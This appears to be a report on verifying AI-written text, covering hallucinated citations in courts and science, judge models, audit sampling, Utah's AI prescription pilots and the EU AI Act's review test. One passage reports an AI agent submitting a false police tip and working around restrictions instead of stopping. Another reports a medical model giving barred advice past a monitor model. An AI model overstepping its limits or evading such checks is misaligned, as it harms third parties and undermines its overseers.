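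The clerk then splits the draft into claims. Its six sentences contain eight claims: the date of the claimant's report, the weekly amount, the number of weeks, the total, the rule, the case, the instalments and the appeal deadline. Three of these are in the second sentence, and a reader who knows that two of them are right can easily accept the third without checking it.

The clerk ranks claims by how much harm an error would cause, not by how doubtful they look, so that the most important ones get checked even if time runs short. The claim about rule 12 comes first, because if it is wrong the claimant may owe nothing. The appeal deadline comes second, because a claimant who trusts a wrong date could lose the right to appeal. The total comes third.

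Two of the claims cite a source. The clerk searches the tribunal's decisions for *Harlow* and finds nothing, so the case is a fabrication. Rule 12 is harder to check, because it exists and deals with repaying overpayments, and a clerk in a hurry would pass it. But its full text lets the office recover money only from claimants who failed to report a change, and this claimant reported the job on 3 March, so the rule doesn't support the conclusion. A clerk who deleted the fake case but left rule 12 in place would make the letter look more reliable while keeping its worst error.

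The clerk next checks the figures against the payment record. It shows seven payments of £90, which make £630, so the letter's total of £720 is £90 too high. If the record had shown eight payments, the mistake would have been "seven weeks", and multiplying the letter's own figures would have led the clerk to change a correct total.

So far the clerk has checked the letter against the file, which can't show what the letter leaves out. The clerk now goes through the file and asks whether the letter should mention each item. A phone note from 20 March records that the claimant rang to ask why the money was still arriving, and that a colleague told them to keep it. This is the later contact that the list had left open, and it could decide an appeal.

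Finally, the clerk writes a line for each claim, such as "Total: payment record, 7 × £90 = £630, draft had £720", and notes anything left unchecked. A colleague can then repeat or question each check, which a bare "approved" wouldn't allow. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe software for medication instructions that keeps such a record automatically, logging which warning triggered a review, which part of the text it concerned and the reviewer's reasons. They haven't yet tested it with users.

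Rule 12 and the phone note both suggest that the office has no right to the money, so whoever made the decision has to look at it again before the clerk sends even a corrected letter. The whole check might take a quarter of an hour, which is reasonable for a letter that takes £630 from someone. But most clerks would need less time to write six sentences about a claim they had already decided, which is another reason to have the clerk make the decision before the model writes.

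A text needs to be checked again after any later edit, because the edit can introduce new errors. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots can fabricate references and checked every one, but the chatbot had added a false reference that only the journal's editor noticed. Masnick reported in June 2026 that a court had caught lawyers for an American campaign group citing fake cases, and that their corrected brief contained more of them.

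### Why long texts are harder to get right

The letter has eight claims, but a briefing paper can easily have 40, and more claims make at least one error more likely. If each claim is 99 per cent likely to be right and errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another no more likely, the chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 33 per cent. The table gives this chance for other lengths and accuracies.

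| Claims in the text | Each 95% likely to be right | Each 99% likely to be right | Each 99.9% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

A 40-claim text has a 95 per cent chance of containing no errors only if each claim is about 99.87 per cent likely to be right. A model's accuracy on single questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a long report is safe to use. If each claim is 99 per cent likely to be right and 30 of the 40 aren't needed, cutting those 30 reduces the risk of at least one error from 33 to 10 per cent with the same model.

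Errors often cluster. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed 30 invented references in only 14 papers, including seven in one paper. Topaz described a cancer paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes an American court that found fault with roughly half the cases cited in one brief. Clusters are to be expected when a single bad step affects many claims, for example when someone asks a model for a whole list of references at once, or when the model works from an outdated document and gets every rule in it wrong.

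When errors cluster, fewer texts contain any, but each faulty text contains more of them. If 1 per cent of claims are wrong, a 40-claim text has 0.4 errors on average, whether or not they cluster. If the errors are independent, one text in three has at least one. If they always come in groups of four, only one text in ten does.

Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. A reviewer who checks five of the 40 claims at random has a 12.5 per cent chance of finding an error if there is only one, but a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one if there are four. If errors are independent, finding one doesn't change the likelihood of errors in the other 39 claims, but in this clustered example it means there are three more. A reviewer who finds a fabricated reference should therefore stop sampling and check every reference. The figures may come from a different step and could be wrong even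 if the references are all correct, so a sample should include claims of every kind.

### Invented cases in court

Courts keep the best public record of failures to do this checking. In 2023, two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking a model for the text of a source it cited does not verify that the source exists.

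Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025 to find out whether they were a problem. It had reached 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him on 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, whom the law expects, at a minimum, to check that a cited case exists. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British count, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

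The number of cases Charlotin logs has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes a similar point in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, comparing an earlier count of about 955 known American cases with the roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000.

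That ratio is reassuring about the courts, but it doesn't show that the models are reliable, because nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases involved AI, and Charlotin can count only the fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. His count for the latest quarter may also rise as he finds more decisions.

The decline may partly reflect a change in the kind of error. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, calls *Mata* "in retrospect, the easy case", because a wholly invented decision is easy to catch. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief.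 The clerk who deleted *Harlow* and kept rule 12 would be doing much the same thing.

Hicks also describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A judge has little chance of noticing a dropped argument, so errors like these will rarely reach a database, even if they are common.

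### Invented references in science

Scientific papers are a good place to measure fabrication because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit, led by Topaz, of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers with more than 125 million references. The audit found about four invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, 98.4 per cent of the affected papers had no correction or retraction.

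Topaz warned against blaming AI alone, since businesses that sell fake papers also contribute, as do weak checks at journals. Review articles had about 57 per cent more invented references than other papers. They have longer reference lists, and Topaz says researchers use AI most often when writing them. Doctors' guidelines rely on reviews, so errors in reviews can spread widely.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. This is hard to reconcile with the *Lancet* audit. Even if all 2.5 million papers dated from 2025, the rate would be almost 590 per 10,000 papers, ten times the highest rate that Topaz's team found. Some of the difference may come from the collections, which include many papers that no journal has reviewed,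 and some from how each team distinguished invented references from garbled ones. Both teams found a steep rise, but the true rate remains very uncertain.

Even specialists in language models publish papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those were from a single conference, EMNLP 2025.

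References need checking even when an AI has done only clerical work on them. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's two authors had used Microsoft's Copilot only to turn the database numbers of their references into a formatted list, and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so published references could not be found in public databases.

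A familiar author's name doesn't prove that a reference is real. Topaz found that fake references typically carry the names of real specialists, a fitting topic and a believable date. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example in which the title and venue belong to a real paper, but none of the listed authors, all prominent in the field, wrote it. A reviewer therefore has to check that the title, authors, year and venue all belong to the same paper, and then open it.

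### Chatbots' answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the best-known test of AI news answers, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of them.

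The 45 per cent figure includes answers whose significant problems were with sourcing or missing context rather than accuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, and included claims that the linked page didn't support and answers with no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of answers, and missing context 14 per cent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while the other three products were all below 25 per cent, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure.

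A reviewer can catch some of these errors by reading the answer alone, but others require checking the source. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, a contradiction anyone could spot. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors contained three bad quotations. Two seemed to be invented, and the third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". A reader could find that change only by comparing the quotation with the BBC article.

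The raters worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, which gave them some reason to be strict. Their questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which is a harder test of sourcing than most users would set. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants were already improving. The BBC found significant issues in 37 per cent of the answers it rated, down from 51 per cent in December 2024, although the earlier round used paid versions of several assistants.

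The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 per cent of people in a large survey were using chatbots for news. A newer test suggests that chatbots' answers have improved but still fail in familiar ways. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the 22 questions in its first report were reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated facts as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A benefits clerk would need to watch for both errors, neither of which involves a made-up source.

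### What software can check

Checking by hand is slow, so offices will want software to do some of it. Three kinds of software help, though each does only part of the work. Detectors that guess whether a machine wrote a text don't help, because a claim can be false whoever wrote it.

Many products now search a collection of documents, such as court decisions or the office's rules, and give the model the most relevant passages to write from. This makes invented sources less likely, but the search can return the wrong passage and the model can misread the right one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Newer tools may do better. The main benefit for the reviewer is a link to the passage, which makes it quicker to check whether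 the source contains the claim.

People can also be mistaken about what their tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that a legal AI platform was connected to her firm's research database and checked its own citations. It did not, and non-existent authorities appeared in eight court filings. An office can test whether its software checks citations by giving it a draft with a made-up source.

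A citation checker compares references with a database of real ones. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that checks legal citations against a database of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. It would catch the cases in *Mata* within seconds. But Hicks, who writes for the project, says it doesn't test whether a case supports the point, so a real case cited for the wrong point will pass. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim of such a case may seem to confirm the citation, because the case often concerns a related area of law.

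Citation checkers also raise false alarms. The audit of computing education began with 464 suspicious references, and its deliberately cautious manual check confirmed only 30 as invented. Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem in the biomedical audit. The final system in that audit, which included human reviewers, was 91 per cent accurate. If a checker wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 125 million genuine references, it would produce 1.25 million false alarms. This hardly matters for a letter with two sources, since the clerk can look up both. A journal that screens thousands of papers needs people to examine what the software flags, and shouldn't accuse anyone because of a flag alone.

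Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, and only a second model acting as a judge can attempt it. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*. Two doctors independently reviewed each of an AI assistant's responses to 1,285 questions and messages from patients about their operations. The judge model then sorted the same responses into the doctors' four categories, and its choice matched theirs for 93.1 per cent of the responses.

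The most important figure for safety is how many incorrect responses the judge passed, which the overall agreement does not show. The doctors had marked 357 responses as incorrect, including incomplete answers and replies to questions outside the assistant's remit. The judge passed 35 of these, or about one in ten. It also rejected 50 of the 928 good ones. Used as a filter, it would have cut the share of incorrect responses from 28 per cent overall to about 4 per cent among those it passed, and left the doctors only the 372 rejected responses to read instead of all 1,285. That is a large benefit, but 35 patients' questions would still have received a bad response.

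The assistant and the judge were also the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes shared mistakes especially likely. The judge did have approved medical guidance to compare the answers with, which probably explains why it caught as much as it did. The study can't show how many of the 35 misses came from shared mistakes, because Collaco and colleagues examined why the judge had rejected good answers but not why it had passed bad ones.

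A judge can miss many more errors when it has learned the same falsehoods as the writer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and a judge normally misses one error in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, ten errors get through. But if the judge has learned the falsehoods behind 40 of the errors, it will pass all 40 and miss six of the other 60, so 46 get through. Asking the same judge again wouldn't help, because it would pass the same 40 errors.

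Using a judge model from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Giving the judge the source and a narrow question is probably more important. A judge that is asked whether the overpayment letter is correct might rely on incomplete knowledge of benefit rules. It is much more likely to detect the problem if it is given the full text of rule 12 and the claimant's report of 3 March, and asked whether the rule allows the office to recover the money. It still won't find the phone note unless somebody gives it the whole file.

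Jerry and colleagues use automated checks to send texts to a person for review, rather than to make the final decision. A person must review the text if the drafted instructions contradict the recorded dose or lack a safety warning. This is a sensible way to use a judge's rejections, but it doesn't catch the errors the judge misses. The clerk should therefore personally check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, including those the judge passes, and read a random sample of what it has approved.

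## When text goes out without anyone reading it

A clerk can check the riskiest claims in one letter, but nobody can do that for every answer an airline's chatbot gives to thousands of customers a day. Many organisations therefore deliberately send text out without a person checking it. Public bodies run bots that explain their rules, medical chatbots question patients at night, and AI agents fill in forms on other people's websites. Each organisation has to decide which texts can go out unread and how it will find out about the ones that shouldn't have.

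### What makes a text safe to send unread

Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a lesson for people who build software with language models, sets out four questions. How costly is a mistake? Can someone reverse it? Does the task need expert judgement or accountability? Does the output affect a person's rights, access, safety or opportunities? For text, it also matters how many texts go out, whether recipients can notice a mistake, and whether they can reach a person. The table applies the main conditions to a benefits office.

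| Condition | Favours sending unread | Favours review first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A second message can correct a wrong appointment time. | A claimant who trusts a wrong deadline loses the right to appeal. |
| Harm per error | The claimant makes an unnecessary phone call. | The claimant can't pay the rent. |
| Whether the recipient can notice | The message repeats the claimant's own address. | The message explains a rule the claimant has never read. |
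| Volume | Reading thousands of near-identical messages would cost a great deal. | One fault could reach thousands of people before anybody spots it. |
| Route to a person | A clerk answers the phone and can correct the record. | The bot repeats its answer. |

These conditions depend on each other. An office can reverse an underpayment at any time, but it won't if the claimant doesn't know the rules well enough to complain.

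An office can compare the harm an error would do with the reading time needed to catch one. If each message takes two minutes to read, 1 per cent of messages are faulty and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, catching one error takes about five and a half hours. That is too long to spend preventing a wrong opening time, which wastes somebody's afternoon at worst, but well worth spending to stop a message that would have ended a family's rent payments.

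### An airline and a police website

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that answer gave the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a British Columbia tribunal ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

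The conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often today's chatbots make mistakes. But a customer today would find it just as hard to catch one in time. Moffatt had no reason to doubt a clear answer on the airline's own website, and had paid for the flights before finding out about the mistake. The link to the correct policy didn't help, because people who have just had a question answered are unlikely to check the answer.

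Air Canada already had the correct rule in writing. A second model that checked each answer about refunds against the policy page would have had a good chance of catching the chatbot's error. So would test questions that staff ran after every change to the chatbot or the policy. Reading a random sample of conversations probably wouldn't have caught it, because few passengers ask about bereavement fares.

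The other failure involved an agent. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal work. The tip ended up marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. It had taken two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

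A customer-service bot has an owner who expects it to send messages. Here the agent sent the harmful text in the middle of other work, so somebody who read only its final answer might never have learned of it. Two simple measures would have helped. Software outside the model could have held any form addressed to a stranger until a person approved it, and someone reading a daily list of submitted forms would have found the tip within a day. An instruction to the model would have been weaker protection, because in most of the cases Anthropic reported, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

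### Can an office know the stakes in advance?

The conditions in the table are useful only if an office can tell which texts matter. Relins and Birks argue that it often can't. The stakes of a police incident summary, for example, depend on who reads it later and why. In another example, software sorts incoming crime reports and consistently gives one kind of crime a low priority. Each decision looks routine, but victims of that crime get less help for as long as the system runs.

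They add that many small uses of AI may have more influence than a single, obviously serious one. If every officer uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, the AI shapes much of what the force knows, in ways that are very hard to audit. They therefore suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes, and want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in police work.

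Text that goes out unread is a serious problem for ordinary advice about automation. Aalto University lists drafting internal notes "that will be checked later" among the tasks suited to full automation, but a busy colleague may rely on a note without checking it.

One response is to require review before a serious decision rather than before the text goes out. The summary goes into the file with a visible mark showing that nobody has checked it, and anyone making a serious decision must first read the original report. This way, nobody has to predict which summaries will matter. However, the rule depends on supervisors who have little time, and the mark can disappear when someone copies the summary into another document.

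The objection also depends on whether a text will enter a record that other people use. It is strong for case notes, summaries and anything else that stays on file, but weak for a message confirming a dental appointment, which has one reader and one use and will rarely affect any other decision.

The crime-sorting example supports a different kind of oversight. An officer who approved the rankings one at a time would probably see nothing wrong with any of them, but an analyst who compared a year of rankings by type of crime could see the pattern. Treating everything as high-stakes would also give reviewers more to read, and they already miss many errors. Relins and Birks avoid that problem by calling for a pause instead of more review, which is reasonable for the police. An organisation that will use a bot anyway still has to decide where its reviewers should spend their time, and even a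 rough sorting of texts would help with that.

### Staged release and what a sample can prove

An office that is unsure of the stakes can remove the checkpoint gradually. At first, a person reviews every text before it goes out. Once the results are good enough, texts go out immediately and an auditor reads a sample afterwards. Later, people review only the texts that the software or a recipient refers to them. The office should still check a small random sample, because software can't refer an error it doesn't recognise. It should set the pass mark for each stage before seeing any results, and return to an earlier stage if errors rise or the supplier changes the model.

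A clean sample proves less than most people expect. Suppose the benefits office sends 20,000 texts, picks 300 at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 clean texts in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 texts is about 5 per cent. The office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, which still allows up to 200 faulty texts among the 20,000. Dividing three by the number of clean texts gives roughly this limit, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean texts. If the auditor finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, or some 315 faulty texts.

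The calculation holds only if the auditor notices every error in the sample. If an auditor who notices only half of them reads 300 texts and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 2 per cent, or 400 faulty texts. Offices should therefore use seeded errors to test their auditors as well as their approvers.

Random samples are particularly bad at finding rare, serious errors. Suppose ten of the 20,000 texts would cost someone their home. A random sample of 300 has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and raising that to 95 per cent would mean reading about 5,200 texts. But serious errors usually cluster in certain kinds of text. If eight of the ten are among 1,000 texts that stop or reduce a payment, reading 300 of those, chosen at random, gives a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one.

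A targeted sample can find only the kinds of problems somebody thought to look for, so the office should also check a random sample. It must then weight the results by the size of the group each sample came from. If auditors find four errors in 200 of the 1,000 risky texts, and one in 100 of the other 19,000, the best estimate is 20 errors in the first group and 190 in the second, or about 1 per cent of all texts. Dividing the five errors by the 300 texts checked would give 1.7 per cent.

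### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying staged release with prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, after waiving rules that reserve renewals for licensed professionals. The patient confirms their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

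The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) names several measures of performance, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any of them. Another company, Legion, must meet numerical thresholds in its own pilot, according to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce.

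| Stage | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each case before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample |

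Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. By the same calculation as before, a company that barely passed could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6 per cent after the first stage and 1.6 per cent after the second.

Other accounts of Doctronic's stages differ from the contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10 per cent of cases, and Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The difference matters because the original list had 192 medicines. If 250 patients each renewed one, each medicine would have an average of 1.3 patients, far too few to show whether the AI handles that medicine safely.

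After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. They thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overly cautious, but regulators welcomed that caution in a new system.

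A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved 97 per cent of all recommended renewals. That figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second doctor did not review the renewals that the first had approved and might have questioned some of them. Neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's first threshold, although the two pilots may not measure agreement in the same way. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

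The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation notes in the AI's defence that doctors agreed with it as often as with each other. The comparison is fair because competent doctors often differ. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months and rated the disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

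But the reviewing doctors judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered, so they could miss whatever it had missed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a pharmacy database shows what a patient has collected, while a full health record may show that their kidneys are failing or that a hospital has told them to stop the drug. Officials chose to encourage access to those records but not require it, partly because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

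They also compared the pilot with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal doctor. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most American states can already issue some emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. Delay also does harm, since researchers have linked about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The memorandum concedes, however, that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that missing records matter most for long-term conditions.

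The same memorandum proposes targeted checks, which the sampling arithmetic supports. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, officials proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines before every renewal, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. People who knew the drugs identified these risks by reading the list, whereas a sample of 250 patients might not have included anyone taking flecainide.

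The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good answer about the first phase, but the board was concerned about what would follow. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

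Episodic review can be adequate if the system stays the same and the samples are large enough. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Evidence from one version or task may not apply to the next, and Utah is already moving on to other tasks. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year programme in which AI will examine people with mild-to-moderate acne and prescribe for them. Acne is a sensible place to start because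 mistakes should usually do little harm, but a good record on renewals is little evidence that an AI can examine skin.

### Letting the machine talk while its advice waits

Utah's stages eventually remove the doctor from most renewals. Google has tested a design that keeps a doctor in every case, but no person reads most of the conversation until it is over. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the company's medical model AMIE that could question patients but not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second model checked each reply before the patient saw it and rewrote any that contained such advice.

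When the conversation ended, the system wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced doctor read both along with the full transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The doctor could do this at any convenient time, because nobody had to supervise the conversation live.

The team tested the design on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants questioned the same actors under the same ban on advice. Experienced doctors reviewed all the work without knowing its source.

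| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the conversation | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Listed the correct diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Independent doctors rated the final result favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Reviewing a case took doctors about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The clinicians were probably better than these scores suggest, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge, because they don't normally work by text while barred from giving advice. AMIE used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, so a newer model might widen the gap.

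The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in about four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent doctors judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half the cases, most often faulting how the reviewer had edited the notes. The design ensures that a doctor sees the advice before the patient does, but the doctor can still make good advice worse or let bad advice through.

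It also depends on the unread part going well. In six of the 60 conversations, AMIE gave individual advice despite the second model, and the patient saw it before any doctor did. AMIE asked about 64 per cent of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40 and 52 per cent for the two human groups, but it still missed about a third. When AMIE doesn't ask a question, the reviewer has to notice from the transcript that the answer is missing.

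A benefits office could divide the work the same way. A bot could ask claimants about their circumstances and collect documents at any hour, while a clerk made every decision. To make the bot less likely to miss a question, the office could give it a fixed list for each kind of claim and have ordinary software keep the conversation open until the claimant had answered or declined each one.

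## What the law counts as human review, and who answers for mistakes

An organisation that has a person review AI-written text may have to prove to a regulator or a court that the reviewer did more than press "Approve". Most laws on human oversight give little guidance on what would count as proof. The most precise test is in Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text that an AI system has written or altered and that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation must label such text as AI-generated or AI-altered unless it meets two conditions. Somebody must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

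An organisation that should have labelled a text and didn't can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### The test for human review

In July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out how it reads the two conditions in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority.

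Correcting spelling and grammar doesn't count as human review, and neither does having an editorial policy, running the text past another AI system, or approving it quickly without engaging with the content. The exception lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed the text off. A newspaper that has a model shorten or translate an approved article must therefore review the new version or label it. Maxim Topaz's experience with the polished commentary suggests that this rule is sensible.

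Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it, and readers must be able to easily find out who holds it and how to contact them.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But regulators will refer to them when they start asking publishers for evidence.

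### Three texts, one of them borderline

Suppose a newspaper in the EU works as Bergens Tidende does in Norway. A model shortens a reporter's story about a council decision, the reporter checks the short version against the original, and an editor approves it. The newspaper doesn't need to label the short version. The reporter's check might take only a few seconds, but the Commission sets no minimum time for review.

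Suppose a website publishes model-written articles about EU policy. A second model checks every claim against the official documents and rewrites whatever it can't confirm, and then an employee corrects the grammar. The website must label these articles however accurate they are, because no person has examined their substance. The Commission gives almost the same example.

This result may seem odd, because the second model could be the better checker. The judge model at the Mayo Clinic missed a much smaller share of errors than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a knowledgeable person could meet the legal test and still catch fewer errors than software that fails it. This has little effect on the website, which only has to add a label. Readers can't judge a text's accuracy by whether it has the label, which shows only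 that AI was involved.

In the borderline case, a model at a public weather institute drafts a storm warning for the institute's social media page, and the forecaster on duty approves it after 40 seconds. The Commission's examples of adequate review include public safety warnings that an official has approved, but the Commission also rules out cursory approval. If the forecaster compared the region, wind speed and times with the forecast, 40 seconds was probably enough, because the warning contains few other facts. If the forecaster read only the headline, the review was inadequate, but the institute's log would look the same in both cases.

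### What falls outside the test

Article 50(4) applies only to published text, which the Commission takes to mean text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read. It doesn't cover private letters, internal reports, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked for it. It also excludes novels and most advertisements, because they don't inform the public on matters of public interest.

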